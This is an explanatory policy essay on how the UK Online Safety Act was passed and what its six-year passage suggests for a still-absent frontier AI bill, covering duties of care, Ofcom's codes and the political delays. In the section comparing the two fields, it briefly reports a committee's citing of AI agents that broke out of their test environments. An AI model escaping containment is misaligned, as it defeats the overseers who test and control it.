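# Lessons from the UK Online Safety Act's passage for frontier AI legislation

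## What is the Online Safety Act, and what does the UK have for frontier AI?

The Online Safety Act 2023 is a UK law that requires social media companies, search engines and pornography sites to manage the risk of harm to their users. It began with a policy paper in October 2017 and became law on 26 October 2023. It is what lawyers call a framework law, meaning that Parliament wrote the duties in outline and left most of the detail to ministers and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

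The UK has no comparable law for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2026 politicians were still debating whether to pass one and what it should contain. The Act is one of the closer precedents because it also dealt with a technology that kept changing while Parliament worked on the bill.

### What the Act covers

The Act covers services according to what they let people do. Ofcom's *Annex 2 legal framework* describes a user-to-user service as an internet service on which users may encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. This category extends far beyond the big platforms, and the UK government's *Online Safety Act* explainer lists dating services, online forums, file storage and instant messaging alongside social media. A search service is any service that is, or includes, a search engine. Sites that publish their own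 pornographic content have separate duties, chiefly to keep children out with robust age checks.

A company's home country makes little difference on paper. The Act covers a foreign service if it has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK market, or can be used in the UK and carries a material risk of significant harm to people there.

Ofcom enforces the Act. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Senior managers can be prosecuted for some failures, such as not ensuring that the firm answers Ofcom's requests for information. In extreme cases, with a court's agreement, Ofcom can require payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to stop dealing with a site. It is less clear how effective these powers are against a firm with no presence in Britain.

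The Act has over 200 provisions in 12 Parts. According to the government's Explanatory Notes to the Act, Part 3 contains "duties of care" for user-to-user and search services. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect others from foreseeable harm, and has long been used in areas such as workplace safety. Section 7 requires every user-to-user provider to assess the risk from illegal content, take measures against that content, give users ways to report and complain, have regard for free expression and privacy, and keep proper records. Services that children are likely to use have further duties about content that is lawful but harmful to children, and the largest platforms have additional duties.

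### Three layers of rules

The rules have three layers: the statute, regulations that ministers make under it, and codes of practice that Ofcom writes. Cyberflashing, the offence of sending someone an unwanted image of genitals, has passed through all three and shows how they fit together.

Section 9 of the Online Safety Act requires a provider to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that users will encounter illegal content on its service. The assessment must consider who the users are, how quickly and widely the service's algorithms can spread content, which functions make offences easier, and how the business model raises or lowers the risk. Section 10 then requires the provider to act on its findings. It must use "proportionate measures" to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content, which is content linked to the offences that the Act's schedules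 designate as priorities. It must also run systems that minimise how long such content stays up, and it must swiftly take down any illegal content it learns about.

Neither section mentions cyberflashing or prescribes a particular technology. These duties are systemic, meaning they concern how a firm designs and runs its service rather than each item on it. A company is not in breach merely because one unlawful image slips through, but it might be if it never staffed its moderation team.

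Regulations are legal rules that ministers make under a power in an Act. Parliament can accept or reject them but normally cannot amend them. The Online Safety Act made cyberflashing a crime for the sender from 31 January 2024 but left it off the list of priority offences. Platforms therefore had to remove a cyberflashing image once they knew of it, but did not have the stronger duty to prevent people from encountering it. Ministers later added the offence to that list, in Schedule 7 of the Act, along with encouraging or assisting serious self-harm. The written statement *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* records that ministers laid the draft before Parliament on 21 October 2025. Parliament's procedural record shows that both Houses finished with the regulations on 9 December and ministers made them on 18 December. They took effect on 8 January 2026,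 eleven weeks after the draft was laid, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on them. They did not change the wording of sections 9 and 10.

Ministers had used the same route a year earlier. *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, made that November, added the sharing of intimate images to the priority list. Regulations also determine which services have the heavier duties. *Key online safety measures and status* (2025), a tracker by the law firm HSF Kramer, dates the thresholds for the largest categories of service to February 2025.

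The third layer is the code of practice, in which Ofcom sets out measures that a firm can take to meet its duties. In *New priority offences* (2026), published on 25 June 2026, Ofcom made cyberflashing a separate kind of illegal harm and told providers to add it to their risk assessments. It also drafted changes to the codes that would extend existing safety measures to services where cyberflashing is a risk. In late June, those changes still had to go through Parliament, although the priority duty had applied to cyberflashing since January.

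Measures in the codes are much more specific than the statute. Each is labelled with the services it covers and the duty it serves. For example, the UK government's *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* proposes a crisis response measure for large services at medium risk of certain harms and services of any size at high risk of them, and labels it as serving the duties in section 10(2) and 10(3).

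Chapter 6 of the Act governs how Ofcom makes a code of practice. Ofcom must first consult many parties, including industry, users, victims, children's representatives, human rights experts and the Information Commissioner. It sends the draft to the Secretary of State, who lays it before Parliament unless he or she intends to direct changes, which the Act allows only on stated grounds. Either House then has 40 days, not counting long breaks, to reject the draft. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code, which comes into force 21 days later. The Act calls for separate codes on terrorism, child sexual abuse and other duties. According to the *Online Safety Act Illegal Content Codes of Practice 2024 explanatory memorandum* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Ofcom combined the illegal content codes into two documents, one for user-to-user services and one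 for search.

This layer is still growing three years after the Act passed. On 16 November 2026 the online safety minister, Ian Murray, laid before Parliament amendments to four codes and a new code on technology that proactively looks for illegal material (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). CNA's *UK regulator tightens rules on online child abuse material* reported that Ofcom expected the new measures to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves them.

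### How a firm complies

Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) sets out four steps that would apply to, for example, a hypothetical dating app with private picture messages and two million users in Britain.

The company first identifies the kinds of priority illegal content it must consider. Ofcom's guidance listed 17 before the cyberflashing change, from terrorism and fraud to animal cruelty. The company also consults Ofcom's Risk Profiles, which list the features of a service that tend to go with each kind of harm. Next, it uses evidence to judge how likely each harm is on its own service and how severe the effects would be, and rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. Then it chooses safety measures, puts them in place and writes down what it did. Finally, it reports the results to whoever is responsible inside the firm and keeps the assessment under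 review. Ofcom recommends reviewing it every year.

A new service has three months from launch to complete its assessment, and an existing service must do a new assessment before making any significant change to its design or operation.

Suppose the risk assessment finds that the app has a medium risk of both cyberflashing and fraud. Ofcom calls a service with a medium or high risk of two or more kinds of harm a multi-risk service, and more of the code's measures apply to it than to a service with one such risk or none. Ofcom sets the threshold for a large service at an average of 7 million UK users a month, about a tenth of the population. The app has two million users, so some of the measures that Ofcom thinks worthwhile only for large services don't apply to it. Under section 10 of the Act, what counts as proportionate depends on the findings of the risk assessment and on the provider's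 size and capacity.

If the company takes the measures in the code that are relevant to its service, section 49 treats it as complying with the duty, which makes the code a safe harbour. It can instead use its own measures, but it must then record them and explain how they meet the duty. When Ofcom assesses those measures, it must consider whether they extend across all areas of the service, including its design as well as its moderation, and whether they protect free expression and privacy. The code is therefore legally optional, but a cautious company will probably follow it because Ofcom could dispute whether the company's own measures meet the duty.

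Much of this happens out of public view. Most providers have to send Ofcom their risk assessment only if it asks. Only the largest services must routinely send a copy and publish a summary.

### The passage of the bill

| Date | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Green Paper | The government put early ideas on internet safety out for discussion |
| April 2019 | White Paper | The government set out firmer proposals on "online harms" |
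| May 2021 | Draft bill | A joint committee of MPs and peers examined the text before its formal introduction |
| March 2022 | Introduction | The bill began its passage through Parliament |
| 26 October 2023 | Royal Assent | The bill became the Online Safety Act 2023 |

Several of the people involved in the Act are still arguing over the result. On 3 November 2026, Sir Jeremy Wright, the Secretary of State who produced the White Paper, and Damian Collins, who chaired the joint committee on the draft bill, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Its inquiry, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), is examining how far the Act's implementation matches what Wright and Collins intended.

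A general election, a pandemic and three changes of prime minister fell between the first and last rows of the table, but they account for only part of the delay. The central duties were already in the UK government's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), which had a risk assessment duty in clause 7 and a safety duty about illegal content in clause 9, the forerunners of sections 9 and 10 of the Act. Ofcom could not enforce the illegal content duties until 17 March 2025, when the first codes were ready. That was almost 17 months after Royal Assent and more than seven years after the Green Paper.

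### What the UK has for frontier AI

Unlike most software, a frontier model has no single purpose. The same system can write code, answer medical questions and act as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. "Frontier" is a relative term, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years. Some powerful models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes their parameters. Anyone can then run a copy, and the developer cannot withdraw the release.

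From the start, the government took a softer approach to frontier AI than to online safety. The Online Safety Act placed legal duties on social media companies, with fines of up to a tenth of revenue. On 27 October 2023, the day after the Act became law, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) ahead of an international AI safety summit it was hosting. It "encouraged" frontier AI developers to publish details of their safety policies.

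Three years on, the law had barely changed. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, and the committee thinks highly of its expertise. But AISI is not a regulator, and it relies on developers agreeing to give it access to their models. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a system is safe.

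*Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary of the autumn Budget by the trade association techUK, reports another £120 million for AISI. The extra funding will pay for more testing of the models AISI can access, but it gives AISI no right to that access. Ros Taylor's PoliticsHome feature *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

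General law applies to AI in part. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), identified the main provisions as discrimination law, data protection law, sector-specific rules and the obligations of public bodies. Using AI does not excuse an employer who sifts job applications unlawfully, for example. But the committee found problems both before and after firms deploy a system, including uncertainty over who is legally liable. Most of these laws cover how people use AI systems or personal data. They provide much less guidance on whether a company should train a very capable model at all, or how securely it should contain one during tests. The Online Safety Act also covers some AI services, though it was not designed with chatbots in mind.

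The government's latest announcements leave this arrangement in place. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs on 30 November 2026 that humans must always keep control of AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a push for international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, a new Cabinet committee on AI and a bill on the cyber security of essential services. Burnham also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The measures did not include a bill on frontier AI, although the MPs' committee had called for one less than two weeks earlier. The committee also wanted a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

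### Why compare the two

The most obvious similarity between online safety and frontier AI is how fast the technology changes. Three years after the Act passed, Ofcom's policy director for child safety, Almudena Lara, described "a paradigm shift that is not fully encompassed within the act", partly because chatbots had become companions, according to Biometric Update's *UK online safety debate turns to who enforces age restrictions*. Any AI statute that takes as long to write will have the same problem, and probably a worse one.

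In both fields, a British regulator also has to deal with a handful of powerful foreign companies. Instagram, Snapchat, X and TikTok all belong to groups based abroad, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most advanced AI models come from firms with headquarters in the United States and China. The similarity is limited, since the Act also covers small British forums, which have no counterpart in frontier AI. Legislators in both fields also struggle to list every harm in advance. The Act lists harms, lets ministers extend the list, and leaves a regulator to work out the measures. Anyone drafting an AI law will be tempted by the same design.

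The comparison is limited partly because the Act could rely on existing criminal law to define many of its harms. When ministers made cyberflashing a priority offence, for example, the law already defined it and courts could interpret the definition. Much of what worries people about frontier AI has no legal definition. There is no settled legal standard for how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or for when a developer has lost control of a system. The MPs' committee listed missing definitions of acceptable harm first among the ten gaps it found.

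The harms also differ in when they can happen and whether anyone can undo them. Section 10 concerns a service that is already running, and it relies heavily on taking content down quickly. A developer cannot take down an open-weight model once other people have copies. Some of the danger comes before there is any service to regulate. The committee cites AI agents that broke out of their test environments, and a duty owed to the users of a service would not obviously have covered those tests.

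## Why did the Act take six years, and is an AI bill on the same path?

The Online Safety Act took 72 months to get from Green Paper to Royal Assent. Ministers spent the first 53 months working out what the law should do, before introducing the bill in March 2022. The bill took another 19 months to pass, including about six months of delay caused by two changes of prime minister. Most of the delay therefore came from forming the policy, and much less from Parliament's timetable.

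### Where the 72 months went

| Stage | Months | Prime ministers | Secretaries of State at the main steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Paper to White Paper (October 2017 to April 2019) | 18 | May | Bradley, Hancock, Wright |
| White Paper to draft bill (April 2019 to May 2021) | 25 | May, Johnson | Wright, Morgan, Dowden |
| Draft bill to introduction (May 2021 to March 2022) | 10 | Johnson | Dowden, Dorries |
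| House of Commons (March 2022 to January 2023) | 10 | Johnson, Truss, Sunak | Dorries, Donelan |
| House of Lords to Royal Assent (January to October 2023) | 9 | Sunak | Donelan |

Each of the first five policy documents came from a different Secretary of State. Matt Hancock signalled in spring 2018 that the government meant to legislate, but it didn't publish a draft bill until May 2021, three years later and under the third Secretary of State to follow him. The ministers' names come mostly from a timeline by Carnegie UK, the charity whose proposal for a duty of care the government took up in its White Paper.

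Theresa May lost office over Brexit in July 2019, three months after the White Paper. Boris Johnson's ministers gave an initial response to it in February 2020 and a full one in December 2020, 20 months after it was published. The change of ministers probably caused some delay, because a new minister has to learn the subject and has little attachment to a predecessor's text. The size of the delay is unclear, because an election and the pandemic fell in the same period. Some of the time also went on real decisions. For example, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that the White Paper proposed a new regulator but the government later gave the job to Ofcom.

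The delay over the next ten months was mostly deliberate. Ministers sent the draft bill to the joint committee in the summer of 2021 for pre-legislative scrutiny, Parliament's term for examining a draft. The committee reported in December, and the government replied and introduced the bill three months later.

In July 2022 the bill was at report stage, when the whole House of Commons debates amendments, and the government expected to finish that stage within weeks. Then Johnson resigned and the bill was postponed. According to the BBC's *Online Safety Bill put on hold until new prime minister in place*, a government source blamed Labour, which wanted a vote of no confidence. Making room for one meant dropping either the Online Safety Bill or a bill on Northern Ireland. Labour's Alex Davies-Jones answered that the government controls the timetable. Her point seems stronger, since ministers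 chose to keep the other bill. They later set a new date of 1 November, but dropped it when Rishi Sunak replaced Liz Truss, according to PoliticsHome's *Flagship Online Safety Bill Delayed For Second Time In Four Months*.

Truss and Sunak had both promised during the Conservative leadership contest to keep the bill but amend it. Sunak was mainly concerned about "legal but harmful" content, meaning lawful material that large platforms would have had to address for adults, such as posts that glorify eating disorders. Under the March 2022 version, Parliament would have approved the types of content covered, according to the UK government's *World-first online safety laws introduced in Parliament*. The largest platforms would have had to state in their terms of service how they treated each type, and Ofcom would have enforced those terms.

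Kemi Badenoch, another leadership candidate, said that Parliament "should not be legislating for hurt feelings". Damian Collins, by then the minister for the bill, challenged critics to find any provision that required platforms to remove legal speech, according to LBC's *Online Safety Bill delay sparks row over child safety and free speech*. Collins was right that the bill had no such provision, but the critics had a better argument about incentives. A company that faces a fine of up to a tenth of its turnover may delete doubtful posts to be safe, and a future government could have used the list to influence what platforms did about lawful speech.

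Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State under Sunak, accepted that argument. On 28 November 2022 she announced that ministers would remove the duties, and in the UK government's *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws* she called the replacement a "triple shield". Platforms would have to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms of service, and give adults tools to filter out certain kinds of lawful content. The change was probably smaller than the debate around it suggested, because large platforms still had to apply whatever rules they set for themselves. But there was no longer an official list, so they did not need a policy on everything it had contained.

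Ministers could not make most of these changes at report stage, as the technology news site DIGIT explained, so they sent a limited number of clauses back to committee. The committee's chair called this "exceptional", according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (First sitting)* (2022). The committee began on 13 December and had a deadline of 15 December.

In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs backed an amendment to jail senior managers for up to two years if they failed to protect children. Labour supported them, and the government faced defeat. Donelan negotiated over a weekend and promised to introduce a narrower version in the Lords, and the rebels withdrew their amendment (BBC, *Tech bosses could face jail after Tory MPs revolt on bill*). The rebellion changed the law but barely delayed it. The bill cleared the Commons that week, and the Lords considered it from 18 January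 to 6 September (UK Parliament, *Online Safety Bill completes passage through parliament*, 2023).

### Who wanted what, and who got it

Both main parties wanted a law, which helps explain why the bill survived four prime ministers. They disagreed over what it should contain.

The groups that gained the most were child-safety charities, such as the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, and parents whose children had died after bullying or exposure to self-harm content online. The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of such content, took place in September 2022, while the bill was paused, and Labour cited it when the bill was delayed again. Every version of the bill kept duties to protect children. In November 2022 Donelan also confirmed a new offence of encouraging self-harm, told larger platforms to publish summaries of their risk assessments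 for children, and gave the Children's Commissioner for England a formal right to be consulted on Ofcom's codes.

The free-speech side, made up of Conservatives such as Badenoch and David Davis and the campaign group Index on Censorship, won on lawful speech between adults. Donelan removed the "legal but harmful" duties and dropped a planned offence of sending harmful communications. The largest platforms would also be able to remove a post or ban a user only if their terms or the law gave them grounds, and would have to offer an appeal. Ruth Smeeth, who ran Index on Censorship, had called the whole bill "fundamentally broken" but did not get the total rethink she wanted.

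Labour's Davies-Jones welcomed the bill "even in its delayed form" at its first main debate in April 2022 (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Bill*, 2022). Labour wanted a broader law, and by January 2023 its culture spokeswoman, Lucy Powell, was accusing ministers of watering the bill down. Labour could not pass its own amendments against a government majority. Its votes made a difference only once, when enough Conservatives rebelled to make a government defeat likely.

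News publishers quickly got the changes they wanted. On 12 July 2022, days before the pause, ministers added a rule that platforms must notify a recognised publisher and offer an appeal before removing its content. They also clarified the protection for readers' comments on news sites. The UK government's *Fact sheet on enhanced protections for journalism within the Online Safety Bill* (2022) sets out both changes.

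The platforms' success in limiting senior managers' liability did not last. In the 2019 White Paper, ministers had raised the idea of making senior managers liable for breaches of the duty of care. They left most of it out of the bill, as City AM's *Tech bosses behind bars* recounts, after a consultation concluded that it could make Britain's technology sector less attractive. The rebels of 2023 brought it back. Donelan limited it to managers whose companies fail to comply with Ofcom's enforcement notices, and said it would not affect people who had acted in good faith.

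Encrypted messaging services such as WhatsApp seem to have gained the least. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, and the companies argued that they could not scan messages for illegal material without weakening encryption for everyone. Parliament nonetheless kept Ofcom's scanning power in section 121 of the Act, which allows the regulator to order a provider to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages.

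The demands for action on illegal content, stronger protection for children, and large fines survived every change of prime minister. They were also popular. In an Ipsos poll of 1,032 adults that the government published with its November 2022 changes, 81 percent said the government should make sure social media companies protect children. Managers' liability survived even though ministers dropped it, because campaigners and backbenchers kept pressing for it for almost four years until a government was weak enough to concede.

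### Did the delay improve the bill?

Sir Jeremy Wright, who produced the White Paper, makes the best case for the slow start. He told the Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that ministers had to choose between a list of dos and don'ts and a duty of care, and that in this field a list goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and Will Perrin, who had developed the duty-of-care idea with her, persuaded him to choose the duty of care. A bill rushed through in 2018 might well have been such a list. But the government had chosen the duty of care by April 2019, month 18 of 72, so avoiding a list can't justify the four and a half years that followed.

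Later stages also improved the bill, at least according to those who had asked for the changes. Ministers extended it to all pornography providers, and the November 2022 package made controlling or coercive behaviour a priority offence. People who thought the legal but harmful duties dangerous can reasonably say that the July 2022 pause saved free speech. Brookings, an American think tank, was less sure, and called the revisions "a mixed bag" in *U.K. government purges legal but harmful provisions*. Ministers took the revisions from announcement through committee in less than three weeks, but the four and a half months before the announcement went mainly on replacing two prime ministers.

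Susie Hargreaves, chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove online child abuse images, said in July 2022 that children would "suffer the most" from the delay (Internet Watch Foundation's *Fears for children as Online Safety Bill delayed* (2022)). Each month of delay also pushed back the work that could only follow Royal Assent. Around the time the bill reached the Lords, Carnegie UK estimated that the full regime would not be running before mid-2025.

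The harm caused by the delay is harder to estimate. The chair of the Communications and Digital Committee told Wright and Woods that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties came into force. If the duties do so little in their first nine months, a few months' delay may have done less harm than campaigners feared. Wright answered that harms are multiplying, so unchanged exposure may not mean the duties are failing. Woods added that the regime is difficult to judge because enforcement has barely begun. Both acknowledged an interest in the Act's reputation, but the point about enforcement is fair.

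Most of the delay looks wasted. The useful changes came from three short pieces of work: the argument over the duty of care, the joint committee's scrutiny, and a few weeks of redrafting in late 2022. The central duties changed little after the draft bill of May 2021. The longest stage, the 25 months between the White Paper and the draft, produced the least.

### The promised AI bill

The government published its first full plan for AI regulation, with a foreword by Donelan, in March 2023, while the Online Safety Bill was in the Lords. The plan asked existing regulators to apply common principles to the ways people use AI. It put off rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, because acting then would be "premature" and might stifle innovation. That October Sunak asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not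 yet fully understand. By February 2024 ministers had come to expect that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but they thought the existing approach sufficient for now.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election went further, promising binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech two weeks after the election, in which the monarch read out the government's legislative plans, was more cautious. The government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers (quoted in Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*), but it did not commit to introducing a bill in that session.

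Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Peter Kyle, who had called for binding rules while in opposition, was now the Secretary of State responsible. He said some of these companies spent more on innovation than the entire British state, and that dealing with them required statecraft normally reserved for other countries.

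No AI bill appeared during that session. The AI dispute that reached Parliament was about copyright, and it dominated the last exchanges between the two Houses over the Data (Use and Access) Bill. In March 2026 the legal site Mondaq (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the next King's Speech was unlikely to include an AI bill.

The report was right. The speech in May 2026 did not include an AI bill. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) that the government had chosen to put AI measures into reforms of particular sectors. The speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create "sandboxes" where companies can test products, including AI tools, under controlled conditions and with fewer of the usual safeguards. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that industry groups liked the sandboxes but complained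 that businesses still lacked clarity.

When Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). In the autumn his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a new reason for waiting. He said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

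The copyright argument is weak. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thinks Narayan overstated the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. British copyright law also doesn't stop a company from training a model abroad and offering it in Britain. Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator but had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

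By December the reason had changed again. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wanted common international safeguards first and domestic legislation afterwards. In under four years ministers have said that a law would be premature, that existing regulators were enough, that sector reforms would be sufficient, that copyright law already covered the problem, and that other countries must agree first. Some of these reasons may be sincere and even correct, but they have changed so often while the conclusion stayed the same that the delay probably has another cause, most likely the fear of driving away investment. Ministers also used the investment argument against managers' liability before 2022.

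### How far the two paths match

In July 2021, 45 months after the online safety Green Paper, the government had published a draft bill and a joint committee was examining it. By December 2026, 45 months had also passed since the AI white paper, and by that measure the AI bill is behind the online safety bill.

Counting from the Green Paper may make progress on AI look too slow, because the AI white paper did not propose a law for frontier models. The comparison is more favourable to AI if it starts from the government's first commitment to legislate, which was Hancock's announcement in spring 2018 for online safety and the King's Speech in July 2024 for AI. Twenty-nine months after the King's Speech, there is no draft AI bill. There was no draft online safety bill at the same stage, in autumn 2020, but the government had published a White Paper that included a duty of care and was a few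 months from its full response. It has published no comparable proposal for frontier AI.

The next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, according to a September 2026 article on Mondaq, because the current session began only in May. A bill introduced then would arrive about 56 months after the AI white paper, close to the 53 that online safety took. If it then needed 19 months in Parliament, it would finish around the middle of 2029, just as this Parliament reaches its five-year limit. Another 17 months for codes would bring enforceable duties in late 2030. Ministers could move faster by introducing a bill that the King's Speech did not mention or by adding clauses to one already in Parliament. In October they proposed adding powers over AI companies to a cyber security bill, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

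The two efforts differ more in who supports and opposes them than in their timing. Ministers changed, but they were always the Online Safety Bill's main sponsors, and most of its opponents wanted to amend it. For frontier AI, the pressure comes from outside the government: two parliamentary committees, members of the House of Lords, and Labour backbenchers such as Darren Jones and Alex Sobel, who has introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence. The government is the main obstacle, though it says it is only waiting. Donald Trump's administration is another obstacle. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

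The companies' positions are mixed. Mondaq notes that some AI chief executives now accept that the pace must slow, and that Anthropic has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. This falls well short of asking for a British statute, but a minister can no longer assume that the whole industry would resist one.

Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the bereaved parents, who could explain to any new minister what the Online Safety Bill was for. Many of the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened. The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, which Burnham said was "enabled using AI tools", came closer, and it visibly changed how he talked about AI. But an attack on a government computer system is unlikely to move backbenchers as the death of a named child did. A manifesto promise is not enough either. Both governments made one, but the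 Conservatives' promise on online safety outlasted three changes of prime minister, while Labour's on AI has so far come to nothing under two prime ministers.

The two cases differ most clearly in what each new minister inherited. Donelan took over a full bill with a disputed category, which could be fixed before carrying on, while Burnham took over only a sentence from a King's Speech. Nobody has yet argued over an AI bill's equivalent of "legal but harmful", because there is no text. Waiting has therefore done little to improve the law, and some of the drawbacks are already visible. Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit one of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1, to AISI for testing before release. A bill could have made that testing compulsory.

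Waiting for other countries adds a risk that the online safety bill never faced, since ministers were happy to call it a world first. Burnham wants the G20 to sign an AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027. If he waits for that agreement before introducing a British bill, the bill could not begin until about the time of the next King's Speech, and its timing would depend partly on a US president who rejects the need for international guardrails.

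## How did the bill's scope grow, and why did it still miss AI chatbots?

The text of the Online Safety Bill roughly doubled between the draft of May 2021 and the Act of October 2023. Most of the new material dealt with additional harms and criminal offences. The definition of the services covered, written 18 months before the release of ChatGPT, hardly changed. The Act, at around 300 pages, therefore covered scam adverts, pornography sites and flashing images that trigger epileptic seizures, but gave Ofcom no clear power to regulate a chatbot that talks to one person at a time.

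### What ministers added

The draft had 141 clauses and five schedules. It ran to 145 pages, according to The Independent, as cited by Payment Expert (2024). When the bill reached the House of Lords in early 2023, it had 212 clauses and 17 schedules, according to UK Parliament's *Ninth Marshalled List of Amendments*, and BCS, the professional body for IT, counted 247 pages. By September 2023 it had grown to around 300 pages, according to *UK Online Safety Bill Enters Final Stages* (Bernard, 2023).

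Ministers announced many of the largest additions within a six-week period shortly before they formally introduced the bill on 17 March 2022. Aldridge (2022), a policy manager at BCS, gave the dates of the announcements and said who had asked for most of the additions.

| Announced in 2022 | Addition | Who had asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Offences of sending harmful, false or threatening communications | The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales |
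| 7 February | More priority offences named in the bill itself, such as hate crime and financial crime | The joint committee on the draft bill and two committees of MPs |
| 8 February | A duty on sites that publish their own pornography to keep children out | The joint committee |
| 25 February | Identity verification and filtering tools for adults on the largest platforms | The joint committee and two committees of MPs |
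| 9 March | A duty on the largest platforms and search services to prevent fraudulent paid adverts | The joint committee, a committee of MPs and others |
| 14 March | The cyberflashing offence | The Law Commission |

The joint committee had the most influence. In the *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022), UK ministers said they had adopted 66 of the committee's recommendations and "expanded" the bill with standalone provisions on specific online issues.

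The bill kept growing after that. Carnegie UK's *The Online Safety Bill* lists a new offence of "epilepsy trolling", or sending flashing images to people with epilepsy. City AM's *Explainer-in-brief* describes how even removing the "legal but harmful" duties led to an addition, the self-harm offence. The Lords then sent the bill back to the Commons with more than 400 amendments.

### Why a bill that is certain to pass attracts additions

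Parliament generally accepts only amendments relevant to a bill's subject. The long title, which opens a bill by stating its purpose, is a guide to that subject. The draft's long title covered "the regulation by OFCOM of certain internet services" and Ofcom's work on media literacy, and few complaints about life online clearly fall outside that description. By Royal Assent, the title also covered communications offences and "connected purposes".

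The bill also grew because parliamentary time is scarce. A government passes only a few dozen bills in a session, so a campaigner whose issue misses one may wait years for the next. Both main parties wanted the Online Safety Bill, so a clause in it was very likely to become law. Each campaigner had good reason to ask for one more clause, and ministers could win over a committee or a group of backbenchers by agreeing, while nobody involved had much reason to protect the bill as a whole.

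Dom Hallas, who ran the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology companies, criticised the bill's breadth in *AI rules cannot mimic the chaos*, a City AM article, as the bill was about to receive Royal Assent. He argued that a bill called "Online Safety" invites every interest group to bring its own online concern, and cited calls for it to ban "everything from ticket-touting to photoshop". He noted that no single law deals with every danger from cars, and that artificial intelligence is not a single technology either. He wanted the people writing AI rules to settle their scope and purpose first.

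Hallas's members had an interest in narrow rules, and his examples are weaker than they look. Labour MPs did use the bill to press the case against ticket touts, but neither touting nor photo editing got its own duty in the Act. Ministers sometimes refused additions. Hallas was more convincing when he argued that a law cannot remove something harmful until people agree on what "harmful" means, and the bill's longest dispute was over that definition.

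Some of the additions were clearly worth having. One closed a gap in the draft, which required social networks to protect children from pornography but did not require the same of sites that published their own videos, because their users shared nothing with each other. The advert duty addressed scams that had lost people money. In *Joint Scrutiny Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill*, the consumer group Which? had pressed for better coverage of fraud. Naming the priority offences in the bill probably saved time, since ministers would otherwise have had to list them in regulations before the strongest duties could apply.

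The communications offences are harder to defend as additions to the bill. They apply to the person who sends a message, and Ofcom doesn't enforce them, so they could have gone into any criminal justice bill. Ministers dropped the harmful communications offence nine months after announcing it. An addition seems easier to justify when it completes a duty already in the bill.

Additions to the bill do not seem to have caused much of the six-year delay. Ministers drafted the early 2022 changes in weeks, and the "legal but harmful" duties, which caused the most trouble, were in the draft from the start. The additions did more harm by making the bill more complicated. The joint committee found even the draft too complicated and asked for a short list of core objectives from which everything else would follow. Ministers replied that this would give Ofcom "unprecedented power" and leave companies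 unsure of their obligations. They kept the detailed duties and definitions and added more.

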